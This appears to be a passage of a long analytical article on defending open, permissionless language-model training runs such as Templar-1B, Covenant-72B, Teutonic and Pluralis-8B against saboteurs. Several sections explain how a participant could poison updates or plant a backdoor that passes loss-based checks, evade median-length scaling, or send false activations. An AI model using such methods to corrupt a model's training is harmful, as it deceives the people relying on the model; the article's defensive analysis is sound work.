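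Scaling also lengthens short updates, which clipping would leave unchanged. If a peer that uploads tiny random numbers reaches the top 15, its update gets the same weight as one from a peer that trained for the whole round. In INTELLECT-1, such an update would have had almost no effect. None of these measures helps if one person controls eight of the 15 places. Learn Bittensor puts the tolerance for mistakes in AI training at 5 to 7.5%, about one peer in 15, but offers no experiment to support that figure.

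Lidin and colleagues write that many of the more sophisticated aggregation rules either add significant overhead or slow convergence, citing earlier papers rather than their own measurements. They consider clipping more practical. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) weakens the argument about overhead by presenting a rule that strongly limits an attacker's influence and whose running time grows only slightly faster than the amount of data. In its experiments, the rule neutralized many known poisoning attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack. Such a rule would have been easier to try in Templar than in INTELLECT-1, because every Templar participant already downloads the 15 updates separately. Compressed updates from a language model might still behave differently from those in the experiments.

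### What the run and the simulation showed

Templar-1B completed its 20,000 rounds. For comparison, Lidin and colleagues trained a model of the same size with AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, using 15 workers that each processed 400,000 tokens per round, the amount Templar's default script aimed for. They also included the published results of a DeMo model trained for the same number of steps on a different dataset. The scores are percentages on three tests of common sense, physical reasoning and elementary science.

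| Model | Training tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar-1B | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| AdamW | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |
| DeMo | 100 billion | 48.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 |

Templar-1B therefore matched the conventional model, and its loss fell faster in the first half of the run. Lidin and colleagues take the faster drop as a sign that the payments worked and peers processed more text than the script required. This is plausible, but nobody could count the tokens that peers used. If they used about 200 billion, Templar-1B needed two-thirds more text than the AdamW model to reach the same scores.

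The results show that a model can learn normally while strangers supply all the updates. It is harder to tell how much Gauntlet contributed, because there was no comparison run without it, and Lidin and colleagues don't report how many peers attacked or cheated.

The paper reports one controlled test of the scoring, a simulation with three peers. The first processed 400,000 tokens per round and the second 800,000. The third paused for three rounds early on and then continued training from its outdated model. The LossScores fluctuated from step to step, but the LossRating of the peer with more data soon rose clearly above the baseline, and that of the outdated peer fell below it.

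None of the three was trying to cheat. Lidin and colleagues publish no test in which a peer copies an update, sends an oversized one or registers twice, and they don't report how many rounds the system needs to remove a saboteur from the top 15. They support the assigned pages by reasoning about how training works, and equal scaling with a remark about what they saw in practice. The team changed both for its 72-billion-parameter run.

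Lidin and colleagues admit that a single bad update can do its damage before the sender's score falls, and that the scoring doesn't detect some malicious updates at all. Gauntlet makes the second problem worse by letting peers train on extra data. A peer could train properly on its assigned pages, add some text that teaches the model a backdoor, and upload the result. The update would pass the comparison between assigned and random text, and the backdoor text need not affect the loss on ordinary web pages. A recomputation check would at least have shown that the update contained something besides the assigned work.

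Sam Dare, founder of Covenant AI, the company behind Templar, later summed up the early days with the advice "Don't fight your miners". In TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI’s TGIF*, he recalled that participants were free to experiment, attack or optimize in ways the team had not expected. The team concluded that it should design payments to make useful work the most profitable choice. That approach can work on people who want TAO, but a saboteur with another motive would treat the lost income as a cost of the attack.

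### The validator with the largest stake

Anyone could train, but peers had to trust the validators that scored them. Bittensor has several validators for each subnet, and each deposits tokens as its stake. A procedure called Yuma Consensus combines their scores into the final payments, so one dishonest validator can't decide alone what everyone earns.

In Templar, the validator with the largest stake chose the 15 peers whose updates went into the model and told new or restarting peers where to find the checkpoint. If that validator were dishonest or hacked, it could fill the list with its own peers, and limiting each peer to one vote in 15 would give no protection. It could also direct newcomers to an altered model. Lidin and colleagues say they chose this design for simplicity and that later versions could decentralize both tasks.

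Honest peers would have had trouble rejecting a suspicious list. The SyncScore measures how far a peer's model is from the validator's, so a peer that combined other updates instead would soon fail the check and lose its income. This rule keeps all the copies identical, but it also makes them follow the validator's mistakes.

The stake gives some protection, since a validator that ruined the run would risk its own deposit, but it measures wealth rather than competence or honesty. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analyzed nearly two years of staking and payment data from all active subnets, found the network vulnerable to a 51% attack, in which one party gains control of more than half the stake, and proposed a cap on large stakes. To lead Templar, a validator needed only more stake than any other validator, not a majority. Additional validators also don't add independent checking in proportion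 to their number, because testing updates takes GPU time and a validator can avoid it by copying the scores that others have posted.

All the updates also passed through commercial cloud storage. Each peer created its own storage bucket, a kind of online folder, at a provider such as Cloudflare and posted the bucket's read key to the blockchain. To send an update to everyone, it wrote one file to its bucket. Peers didn't have to accept connections from strangers or configure firewalls, and the provider's timestamps showed whether a file had arrived within the put window. Validators could also examine each peer's update separately, as in Psyche.

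In exchange, the run depended on the provider. Lidin and colleagues name reliability as the drawback, since an outage would stop all communication. The provider could also have withheld a peer's file or given it a late timestamp, and the peer would then have received the 0.75 penalty. Lidin and colleagues describe no second channel through which the peer could have proved it uploaded on time.

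## Covenant-72B: open admission at 72 billion parameters

For its next large run, Covenant AI kept Templar's open registration, cloud storage and Gauntlet scoring but trained a model sixty times the size of Templar-1B. Training began on September 12, 2025. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues reported that the finished model, Covenant-72B, had 72.7 billion parameters and had trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all of them web text. Training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as INTELLECT-1, by the estimate used above for Consilience. At least 70 registered identities contributed at some point, and no round used more than 20 updates.

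### SparseLoCo

Peers that use DeMo, Templar-1B's compression method, normally exchange updates after every training step. Covenant AI replaced DeMo with SparseLoCo, an optimizer that has each peer train alone for multiple steps, as in DiLoCo, and then heavily compress its update before sharing it.

1. Peer *r* starts from the shared parameters θ, trains alone for 30 steps and arrives at θᵣ. Its pseudo-gradient is Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
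2. It adds what it left out of earlier updates, eᵣ, reduced by a factor β = 0.95. The total is βeᵣ + Δᵣ.
3. It cuts this total into blocks of 4,096 numbers, keeps the 64 largest in each block and rounds each of those to 2 bits. The result, Δ̂ᵣ, is the update it uploads.
4. It stores the rest for next time: eᵣ ← βeᵣ + Δᵣ − Δ̂ᵣ.
5. Every participant downloads the selected updates, averages them and moves the model: θ ← θ − α · average(Δ̂ᵣ), with α = 1 for most of the run.

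Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending the whole block at 32 bits per number would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as many.

SparseLoCo's last step has no outer momentum, so a bad update moves the model only once, whereas in INTELLECT-1 it would also have affected later rounds. The step applies the average itself, not only the signs as in Templar-1B, so larger values in an update change the model more.

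SparseLoCo also makes a peer's work harder to repeat. Each update includes leftovers that the peer stored from earlier rounds, which take 13 or 14 rounds to lose half their weight. A checker would need those leftovers as well as the peer's text and inner optimizer state. Gauntlet avoids this problem because it doesn't repeat peers' work.

### Scaling by the median length

Without the sign step, the run needed another way to stop oversized updates. Templar-1B's fixed update length of 1 wouldn't work with SparseLoCo, because it would also fix the size of the step even as a falling learning rate shortened the peers' real updates.

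Lidin and colleagues therefore scaled updates relative to their median length. They describe this only in words, but the natural reading is

Δ̂ᵣ ← Δ̂ᵣ · *m* / ‖Δ̂ᵣ‖, where *m* is the median of all the lengths ‖Δ̂ᵣ‖.

Suppose 19 updates have length 1 and a saboteur's has length 1,000. A plain average would move the model by 50 in the saboteur's direction. The mean length is about 51, so scaling every update to the mean would let the saboteur enlarge everyone's step. The median length is still 1, so scaling to the median reduces the saboteur's contribution to 0.05. Attackers would need about half of the places to control the median.

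The rule limits the length of the whole update but not how a peer distributes it. Covenant-72B has almost 18 million blocks of 4,096 parameters. An honest update of length 1, spread evenly, has a length of about 1/4,200 in each block. A saboteur who put nearly everything into one block would contribute about 1/20 there after averaging, moving that block about 200 times as far as a normal round does. Templar-1B's signs made such an attack impossible. The loss test would catch it only if the validator happened to test that peer and the damage affected the sample text. Measuring length layer by layer would reduce this weakness, but Lidin and colleagues don't say whether they did this, and they publish no test of the scaling against an attacker.

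### Copying and spare peers

The run kept Templar-1B's test for copied work. Lidin and colleagues write that a peer received a negative score if its update improved the model more on other text than on the peer's assigned text. In Templar-1B, the same result only lowered a running average. The newer description sounds stricter, but it includes no formula and may just summarize the old rule.

The comparison may have been less reliable because peers' assignments could overlap, so a peer might have copied an update from someone assigned some of the same text. Error feedback may also have made it less reliable, since it mixes parts of earlier assignments into the current update. Lidin and colleagues don't report how often honest peers failed the comparison or it exposed a copier.

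The Covenant-72B team also set the rewards so that slightly more peers were active than the 20 whose updates could count in each round. If one dropped out, another was already training and could take its place in the next round. Updates beyond the 20 went unused, but the surplus let the validator reject a doubtful update and still fill all 20 places.

### What the participation figures mean

On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs included. The other seven or eight, about 31%, were left out, but these figures don't show that they were all bad peers caught by the validator.

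Some of the difference is spare capacity. If exactly 24.4 peers had been active in every round and all had sent perfect work, the limit of 20 would still have excluded 4.4 of them. That leaves an average of 3.1 empty places, which spare capacity can't explain. This split is only illustrative, because participation varied and some rounds may have had fewer than 20 active peers. Lidin and colleagues mention failed validation checks, low-quality updates and suspected copying as reasons for rejection. The report doesn't break the rejections down by reason, so its figures don't distinguish a peer with a slow connection from a saboteur.

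The gap could also understate the number of attackers. A saboteur whose update passed the tests would be among the 16.9.

The 70 identities may represent fewer than 70 participants, because one person can register on Bittensor several times. Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound on the number of distinct participants, because a registration can change hands and they counted only the registration numbers. That would be right if nobody held more than one registration. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* describes more than 70 "independent contributors" with commodity GPUs and home internet connections, but the registrations don't show that the contributors were independent, and the GPUs were among the most powerful that Nvidia sold.

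### When fewer peers came than planned

The team had to change the training schedule because fewer peers took part than expected. Each peer's learning rate was supposed to rise to a peak and then fall along a smooth curve to a tenth of the peak over a set number of steps. With fewer peers, each round covered less text, so reaching the planned number of tokens would have taken more rounds, and the learning rate would have fallen too early.

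Around local step 80,000, the team held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps (450 rounds, or about a week at the run's normal pace), then let it continue to fall. The pause did no visible harm, but it shows that open admission makes planning harder even without attacks, because an organizer who can't recruit or retain particular participants doesn't know how much computing power will be available.

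Around step 110,000, the loss and several other measurements stopped improving. The team reduced α from 1 to 0.65, so that each round moved the model 65% as far, and progress resumed. Lidin and colleagues treat the stall as an optimization problem, which it probably was. But a steady supply of poor updates could also flatten a loss curve, and a smaller α would reduce their effect. Lidin and colleagues don't say whether anyone examined individual peers' updates for a cause.

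### Faults that appear only in the progress post

The March report describes a smoother run than Templar Research's own *Checkpoint-One*, a progress post from early in the run that lists several operational problems.

The most serious problem was that the validator sometimes ran out of memory and became unstable because the model was so large. The validator also maintained the checkpoints that peers used to join or catch up, so its failures could leave peers with outdated models. The team added fixes, but Templar Research doesn't say how many rounds the failures affected.

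Peers also fell out of sync on their own or uploaded outside the permitted time. The team revised the reward mechanism during the run to discourage this. The March report describes one version of Gauntlet and gives no dates for the changes, so the participation figures probably combine rounds under different rules.

The headline figure of 1.1 trillion tokens is an estimate, because nobody could count the text that peers used. Templar Research calculated it from the number of peers and the standard settings, then applied a correction because some uploads failed altogether. At the standard settings, 16.9 peers would process about 199 million tokens in a round, or 1.22 trillion over the 6,100 rounds of the main phase. Lidin and colleagues give 1.09 trillion for that phase, about 10% less, and don't explain the difference.

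Templar Research mentions few loss spikes and no attacks. The post covers only the early part of the run, however.

### How open the run was

Templar Research invited anyone in the world to take part, "with no approval process required", whereas the organizers of INTELLECT-1 and Consilience controlled who could join.

The hardware requirement excluded almost everyone. A peer needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-center GPUs a generation newer than INTELLECT-1's H100s, to have a realistic chance of earning rewards. The average of 24.4 active peers therefore represents at least 195 of these GPUs. To address this, Covenant AI presented a new version of SparseLoCo in TAO Daily's *TGIF #20*. It would split a model between smaller machines so that consumer GPUs and even MacBooks could contribute to later runs.

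Expensive hardware provides some defense. If each identity has to do a full peer's work to reach the top 20, an attacker needs about 80 B200s to take ten places. This defense depends on the copying test, because an attacker who can send one update under several names doesn't need the extra machines.

Open entry also gave participants less freedom than Gauntlet's designers had intended. According to Templar Research, when peers became faster, the team usually noticed and shortened the peers' processing time. This made the token estimates more reliable but removed part of the advantage of being faster. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* reports that the team concluded peers had little room to optimize, given token prices and the cost of B200s, and that their performance no longer improved as it had in smaller runs.

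A few parties kept control over the model. As in Templar-1B, a leading validator chose which updates counted. Templar Research says that the validator with the largest stake, "or the most trustworthy one", maintained the checkpoints, but it doesn't say who judges trustworthiness. The team decided when to hold the learning rate, reduce α and revise the rewards. The last stage of training wasn't open to outside participants. Covenant AI turned the base model into a chat model offline, using another 14.8 billion tokens.

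### The finished model

Lidin and colleagues used the same software to test Covenant-72B, the two earlier internet-trained models and several conventionally trained ones, and gave none of them worked examples. K2 is an open model from the LLM360 project, and LLaMA-2-70B is Meta's 2023 model. All scores are percentages.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
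| Parameters | 10B | 40B | 72B | 65B | 70B |
| Training tokens | 1T | 1.2T | 1.1T | 1.4T | 2T |
| Admission | Whitelisted | Whitelisted | Open | Data center | Data center |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
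| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B scores far higher than the other two internet-trained models, though it is also larger, and the Consilience checkpoint came from early in its planned run. Its results against the data-center models are mixed. It beats K2 on three of the seven tests, and it beats LLaMA-2-70B on two with little more than half as much training text.

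Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU came from the final phase of training. Before that phase, it scored 62.5%, below both data-center models. The team then trained it for 90 more rounds on 14.2 billion tokens of selected material, including instructions, code and mathematics, and the score rose to 67.1%. Most of the other scores changed by less than one point. Differences of a few points between these models therefore reflect the choice of training text more than the trustworthiness of the peers.

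The scores rule out gross sabotage. If someone had repeatedly pushed the model in random directions, or replaced a large share of the useful updates with noise, it would not compete with K2. The scores are much weaker evidence against a mild attack. Covenant AI didn't train another model of this size on the same text with trusted machines, so nobody knows what Covenant-72B would have scored without any bad updates. If attackers had wasted 5% of the training, the scores could look much the same.

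A backdoor could leave every score unchanged, because the seven tests are unlikely to contain the phrase that triggers it. A larger set of ordinary tests would have the same limitation.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

After the training finished, Covenant AI turned subnet 3 into a contest called Crusades. Participants submitted training code instead of training a model themselves, and validators ran the code on standard GPUs to measure how efficiently it trained. According to the *TGIF Recap*, participants "broke" the first version within a day, and the team had to relaunch it. TAO Daily doesn't explain the exploit, but the speed is informative because the participants, much like the peers in Covenant-72B, had money at stake and a fixed score to beat.

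TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* explains that the subnet also began withholding, or "burning", more of its rewards. It burned half of them during the 72B run and 95% during the contest, or 100% if anyone detected cheating. The top entrant received the rest.

On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. In a statement quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Jacob Steeves, who co-founded Bittensor and co-wrote the Gauntlet paper, of keeping effective control over a network that supposedly had no single controller. Dare said that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's three subnets, removed the team's power to moderate its own channels, declared its infrastructure obsolete and sold tokens to put pressure on the company.

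Steeves replied the next day, in posts quoted in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He wrote that he had no power to suspend payments, and that he had sold some of his holdings in the subnets' own tokens because the subnets weren't running and were burning nearly all their rewards. Any holder's sales reduce a subnet's share of new TAO, and he put his at less than 1% of what he had invested. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism. The Block notes that he didn't answer the wider accusation that he controlled the three-person group responsible for network upgrades.

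The explanation of Crusades shows that the burning was Covenant's own policy, which supports that part of Steeves's account. The description "not running" is less fair to subnet 3, where the contest was active. Dare's conduct also drew criticism. *The Bittensor Schism* reports that he sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, within hours of the announcement.

The dispute came after training had ended and gives no reason to doubt the model's weights, but it exposes a weakness in a defense that relies on payments. Gauntlet depends on honest work being the most profitable choice, but the value of its payments depends on token prices, which one large holder can change by selling. If the dispute had started halfway through the run, honest peers might have left because their income had collapsed, while saboteurs would have had no such reason to leave.

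### Teutonic: one winner instead of an average

Steeves rebuilt subnet 3 under the name Teutonic and started it on April 13 with a model of 0.9 billion parameters. In TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, he says that he wrote Templar's original mechanism and now considers it too limited, because everyone had to use the same hardware and had few ways to improve. In Teutonic, participants take the current best model, the "king", train it however they like and submit the whole model as a challenger, rather than submitting updates to be combined.

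The first large competition ran from June 2 to August 10, 2026. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the test that a challenger had to pass. An evaluator measures both models' loss on the same text sequences and calculates the improvement on each:

*dᵢ* = *Lᵢ*(king) − *Lᵢ*(challenger).

It then randomly resamples these differences 10,000 times to estimate a cautious lower limit on their average. The challenger becomes king only if that limit exceeds 0.0015. The test text depends on a blockchain value tied to the submission, to prevent participants from tailoring a model to the text. *Zeno* also required that the sample come after the update.

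The challenger became king in 203 of the competition's 2,163 duels. At the significance level of 0.001, luck would account for about two of those wins, even if every challenger's true improvement had been exactly at the threshold. So nearly all the winners really reduced the loss on the test text.

This protects against crude damage better than anything in Covenant-72B, because every change is tested before it enters the model. It is weaker against a backdoor, because a winning challenger sets every parameter, whereas a peer in Covenant-72B supplied one of up to 20 updates, all scaled to similar lengths. Someone who finds an honest improvement of 0.01 could add a hidden behavior that reduces that gain by 0.005 and still win comfortably. No one knows what text the winners trained on. Dendrite Holdings doesn't name the 12 datasets used for evaluation, and the model card contains no analysis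 of whether benchmark questions had leaked into the training data.

That last omission matters because the scores are high. Despite its name, the model has only 8.6 billion parameters, but it scored 75.3% on MMLU, compared with 67.1% for Covenant-72B, and averaged 62.3% over 11 tests, compared with Covenant-72B's 57.6%. Dendrite Holdings selected king number 191 as the best, although 12 later kings had each beaten their predecessor in the loss test. It doesn't say why, but lower loss on the evaluation text may no longer have meant a better model.

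Teutonic has since published a starting point for its next competition, a still-untrained model with random weights and about 110 billion parameters, of which roughly 7.3 billion are active for any one token.

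## Pluralis and IOTA: runs that split the model between participants

Every Covenant-72B peer had to hold and train a complete copy of the model, which is one reason each peer needed eight data-center GPUs. Pluralis Research, a company that organizes open training runs, and Macrocosmos, which operates Bittensor's subnet 9, split a model into stages of a few consecutive layers and give each peer only one stage, so a single gaming GPU is powerful enough to contribute. Pluralis trained three models this way in 2025 and 2026, with little protection against false data. Macrocosmos designed IOTA, a system in which peers and validators repeat parts of each other's work.

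### Sabotage from the middle of a model

The first stage turns text into activations, lists of numbers that represent what the model has computed so far. Each stage processes the activations and passes them on, and the last stage computes the loss. Gradients, which measure how a change in each stage's output would affect the loss, then travel back through the stages. Several peers hold copies of each stage, work on different text, and average their weights from time to time.

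Suppose a stage with weights θ turns the activations *X* into *X′* = *f*(*X*; θ). It finds the gradient for its own weights with the chain rule:

∇_θ *L* = (∂*X′*/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇_X′ *L*.

In a data-parallel run, an honest peer computes everything in this formula itself, but when the model is split between participants, it receives *X* from the previous stage and ∇_X′ *L* from the next. If either is false, an honest peer will do the arithmetic correctly and still produce a harmful update. A checker who repeated the peer's work from the same inputs would find nothing wrong.

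A few bad peers can also reach a large share of the training text. If there are five stages with 16 equally fast peers each, and one peer in each stage is bad, then 5 of the 80 peers are bad, or about 6%. But each sample of text passes through one randomly chosen peer per stage, so its chance of passing through at least one bad peer is 1 − (15/16)⁵, or about 28%.

Templar's loss test is hard to apply when the model is split between participants. Templar's validators applied one peer's update to a complete model and measured the change in loss. A peer that holds only four layers needs other peers to compute a loss, so a high loss shows that something went wrong along the route, but not where. An organizer who holds copies of all the stages can still test the whole model.

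### The three Pluralis runs

The first, Node0-7.5B, was built on Hivemind, the library used for the volunteer runs of 2021, and lasted just over three weeks. Pluralis-8B came next and was by far the longest. It used about 3.1 × 10²² operations, roughly half as many as INTELLECT-1. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes Pluralis-13B as a systems test of a new architecture.

| | Node0-7.5B | Pluralis-8B | Pluralis-13B |
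|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | May 14 to June 23, 2026 | September 2026 |
| Training tokens | 36.6 billion | 500 billion | 62.4 billion |
| Participation | 303 participants | 330 outside machines from 176 operators | No figure given |
| Pluralis' share of computing capacity | No figure given | At least 30%, probably over half | No figure given |

The figure of 500 billion tokens comes from the technical report on the second run, by Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. The company gives 531.8 billion in its own list of runs and doesn't explain the difference.

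Pluralis's share of the computing power for Pluralis-8B has to be inferred from partial information. The company supplied all the machines for the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps. On May 19, just before the main wave of outside machines arrived, its public dashboard showed Pluralis providing 92% of the computing power and outsiders 8%. Later, outsiders could join only the five middle stages, which held 20 of the model's 32 layers. Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone, with 8 and 16 machines, and also ran 4 machines in each middle stage.

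In a stable period halfway through the run, the first and last stages had 12,091 of the network's 39,749 teraflops (trillions of operations per second), or 30%, which is about 504 teraflops for each machine in those stages. If the 20 Pluralis machines in the middle stages were of the same type, the company supplied about 56% of the total. These figures measure capacity, not work done, and the machines in the middle stages were idle more of the time.

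### Who could join

Avraham and colleagues call Pluralis-8B permissionless, and nobody at Pluralis had to approve applicants. Contributors needed a Hugging Face account, but the account token served only to identify them, according to Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*. As in the volunteer runs, one person could open several accounts.

Each participating machine needed a GPU with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory and a 200-megabit connection. Pluralis admitted consumer and workstation GPUs but only one data-center GPU model, to test the system under difficult conditions. Round-trip latency to the other machines could not exceed 80 milliseconds, which routinely excluded machines outside North America, according to Pluralis' *Quick Start*.

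The run had room for about 60 outside machines at a time. It received 3.3 million join requests from 612 internet addresses and accepted 695. Most of the other requests came from software that kept resending them while the run was full. The wait would have slowed an attacker who wanted many places, but no more than it slowed anyone else.

A server called the Authorizer admitted peers. It checked that each applicant was running an unmodified copy of Pluralis' program and issued a signed credential, much like sahajBERT's temporary passes. Peers checked each other's credentials directly. The credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could expel a peer by refusing to renew its credential.

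The program check was the only measure aimed at false training results, and it examined the software rather than the results. Avraham and colleagues don't explain how it recognized an unmodified copy. Such checks are hard to make reliable on a machine that the contributor controls, because an altered program can send the answers that the original would have given. Pluralis publishes its code in its GitHub repositories, node0 and agora, so anyone can study the original. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, the company's engineering post on the first run, Snewin calls the same kind of check "a weak form of verification".

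Less than 0.5% of the rejected requests failed because of an outdated or modified program, a closed network port or an invalid token. Avraham and colleagues don't give a separate figure for modified programs, so outsiders can't tell how many people tried to join with one.

### What contributors could touch

Pluralis limited the risk mainly by doing the most sensitive jobs itself. Its own machines in the last stage computed the loss, so a contributor could not report a false one. Its machines also did all the averaging in Pluralis-8B, where contributors sent in their weights and received the averages back. In Node0, each peer had averaged part of the update for its stage and could have returned a false result, a problem that Gorbunov and colleagues solved with random checks. Avraham and colleagues give reliability as the reason for the change, since a contributor who disconnected during averaging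 would have left part of the model unaveraged. The change also stopped contributors from returning false averages.

The company's machines did not check what contributors sent them, however. The averaging worked as follows. Every 20 steps, the peers in a stage averaged 5% of their weights, a different 5% each time, so that each weight had its turn once every 400 steps. This ran in the background while training continued. Each machine that did the averaging computed

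*x̄* = Σᵢ *wᵢxᵢ* / Σᵢ *wᵢ*,

where *xᵢ* is the value from peer *i* and *wᵢ* is the number of samples that the peer had processed since the last round.

This is a plain average weighted by the number of samples each peer says it processed, with no median or clipping. If 15 honest peers have processed 100 samples each and a saboteur claims 1,500, the saboteur gets half the total weight instead of a sixteenth. The programs that sent out the samples could have supplied the true counts, but Avraham and colleagues don't describe checking the peers' claims against them. The Pluralis machines in the stage would have adopted the bad average too. The company saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, about seven hours of training, and had automatic alerts for a diverging loss or exploding gradients, so it could probably have recovered from an obvious attack.

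Newcomers went through a waiting period that resembles the probation of Gorbunov and colleagues. A new peer downloaded a slightly outdated checkpoint of its stage from Pluralis' cloud storage. For 400 steps, it received the averages but no text to process. For another 100 steps, it processed real samples to warm up its optimizer. Its own weights did not count toward the averages during either period. The wait kept outdated copies from pulling the others back toward older weights. Avraham and colleagues saw no significant jumps in the loss when newcomers became full members.

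The waiting period did not test whether peers were honest. A peer failed it only if it kept missing averaging rounds. A dishonest peer could also affect the others during the last 100 steps. Its weights were left out of the average, but it sent activations to the next stage and gradients to the previous one, where honest peers used them to compute their own updates.

Programs called trainers carried the samples between stages. Pluralis ran all of them, 745 at the run's normal speed. If a peer failed to respond, the trainer used another copy of the stage and avoided that peer for a while. Trainers also gave more samples to peers that returned results quickly. This makes sense for honest peers of different speeds, but a peer that returned made-up numbers without computing anything would look very fast and get extra work.

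Because each stage had several copies, a trainer could also have checked a contributor's work by occasionally sending the same sample to the contributor and to one of the company's machines in that stage, then comparing the activations. The comparison would have had to allow for rounding, as in Psyche, and for larger differences between the copies, which each took their own training steps between averaging rounds. Those differences were large enough to affect training in a test with a smaller model. When Avraham and colleagues had one copy process a sample and a different copy compute its gradients, the loss after 8,000 steps was about 0.4 higher than when the same copy did both. The main run therefore sent each gradient back along the sample's original route.

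### Faults in Node0 and Pluralis-8B

Averaging failed often in Node0. Snewin reports that some peers averaged with only 10% of the others in their stage. A peer that missed a round continued with its own weights and drifted from the rest. Retrying would have held up training too often, so Pluralis let peers drift and corrected the drift by averaging a small share of the weights after every five steps.

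Node0 compressed its gradients and used error feedback, in which each peer keeps a record of the values that compression leaves out. A bug made this record wrong even for honest peers. When averaging failed, peers updated their records anyway, as if the others had received the compressed part. The developers added a backup of the record, which a peer restored after a failed round.

Averaging was more reliable in Pluralis-8B. In the middle stage, which Avraham and colleagues examined most closely, the averaging machines received 99% to 100% of the weights they expected in a typical round. Returning the results was less reliable. Contributors often missed a quarter of them because the transfer from one of the four averaging machines had failed, and in many rounds at least one peer received nothing. Weights drifted apart noticeably around steps 10,000, 40,000 and 50,000, then converged again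 when averaging recovered. Avraham and colleagues measured the drift only on Pluralis' own machines, so an altered copy on a contributor's machine would not have shown up directly.

Peers joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once. The loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. Avraham and colleagues don't know the cause, but suggest an operator's decision to withdraw, an outage at a computing provider or a network fault. If one operator controlled all those machines, it could have sent false data from all of them.

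The program shut itself down after repeated failures. In Node0, Pluralis had evicted peers that failed two averaging rounds in a row, which a peer could avoid by failing every second round. Pluralis-8B changed the limit to two failures in any three rounds. The program also stopped immediately if it found invalid values, such as infinities, in its gradients. Both rules work only if the peer runs unmodified software. The second might help an attacker, because a peer that deliberately sent back invalid gradients could make honest peers in earlier stages shut down. Avraham and colleagues mention no filter that would reject such values on arrival.

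They tested failures while training a 1-billion-parameter model by making peers hang or disconnect during averaging. Training slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected peers completed a round, and it recovered once the failing peers were gone. The tests covered only crash faults, and no peer sent false activations, gradients or weights.

The loss curve is the best evidence against crude damage in Pluralis-8B. The company trained the same architecture on the same data in a reliable cluster for 27,000 steps. The public run's loss stayed close to the cluster run's but slightly above it. Avraham and colleagues attribute the gap to missed averaging, participants joining and leaving, and differences between machines. A small amount of sabotage could also have contributed, and the comparison covers less than half the public run.

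### Whether Pluralis has added a defense

In May 2026, when Pluralis-8B was beginning, Pluralis' *Overview* said that a public run would eventually attract people who wanted to disrupt it. It listed defense against them as future work, "not yet implemented". Snewin had earlier named two possible defenses, verifying the work in each stage and using an optimization method that tolerates Byzantine peers.

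The company's later publications describe neither. The July technical report adds details of admission and credentials, but Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator has no direct way to confirm that an admitted machine is doing its work. Pluralis' *Training Architecture* (November 2026), which covers the design tested in Pluralis-13B, also describes a central server where peers post signed records of their address and progress. As with sahajBERT's signed requests, the signatures show who posted a record but not whether it is true, and the description includes no test of activations, gradients or weights. The gap therefore appears to have remained after the September run.

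The new design may have made activations harder to check. In Pluralis-8B, all activations between stages passed through the company's trainers, which could have inspected them. Peers now send activations directly to each other. The receiver replies that it has accepted the data, is too busy or has dropped it, and the sender tries another peer if necessary. This avoids routing data through the trainers and handles crashes well, but most of the traffic no longer passes through the company's machines.

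### IOTA: two peers for every average

Macrocosmos expected some participants in its subnet to fake their work, because they earn TAO for it. Before IOTA, each participant in subnet 9 trained a whole model alone and the reward went to the best one, as in Teutonic. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025), the technical primer for the new system, describes how participants would instead train one model together. A central program called the orchestrator assigns each peer one or more layers, and the peers pass activations to each other through shared online storage.

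For averaging, IOTA gives each piece of the work to two peers.

1. The orchestrator lists every possible pair among the *N* peers that hold the same layer. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs.
2. It divides the layer's weights into the same number of segments and randomly assigns one segment to each pair.
3. Both members of a pair download that segment from all the peers in the layer, average it and upload the result.
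4. The system compares the two results, and all the peers download the averaged segments.

With 50 peers there are 1,225 segments, and each peer shares exactly one with each of the other 49. If the two results for a segment differ, that segment alone doesn't show which peer is wrong, but the pattern across all segments can. Suppose 10 of the 50 peers return false averages. An honest peer disagrees with those 10, while a deceptive peer disagrees with at least the 40 honest ones. Quinque and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of 50 peers in which the 10 deceptive ones appear as dark lines.

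Once the system has identified them, it can use the honest partner's result. Only the segments that belong to two bad peers are lost, so with *k* bad peers the share of good segments is

1 − *k*(*k* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)).

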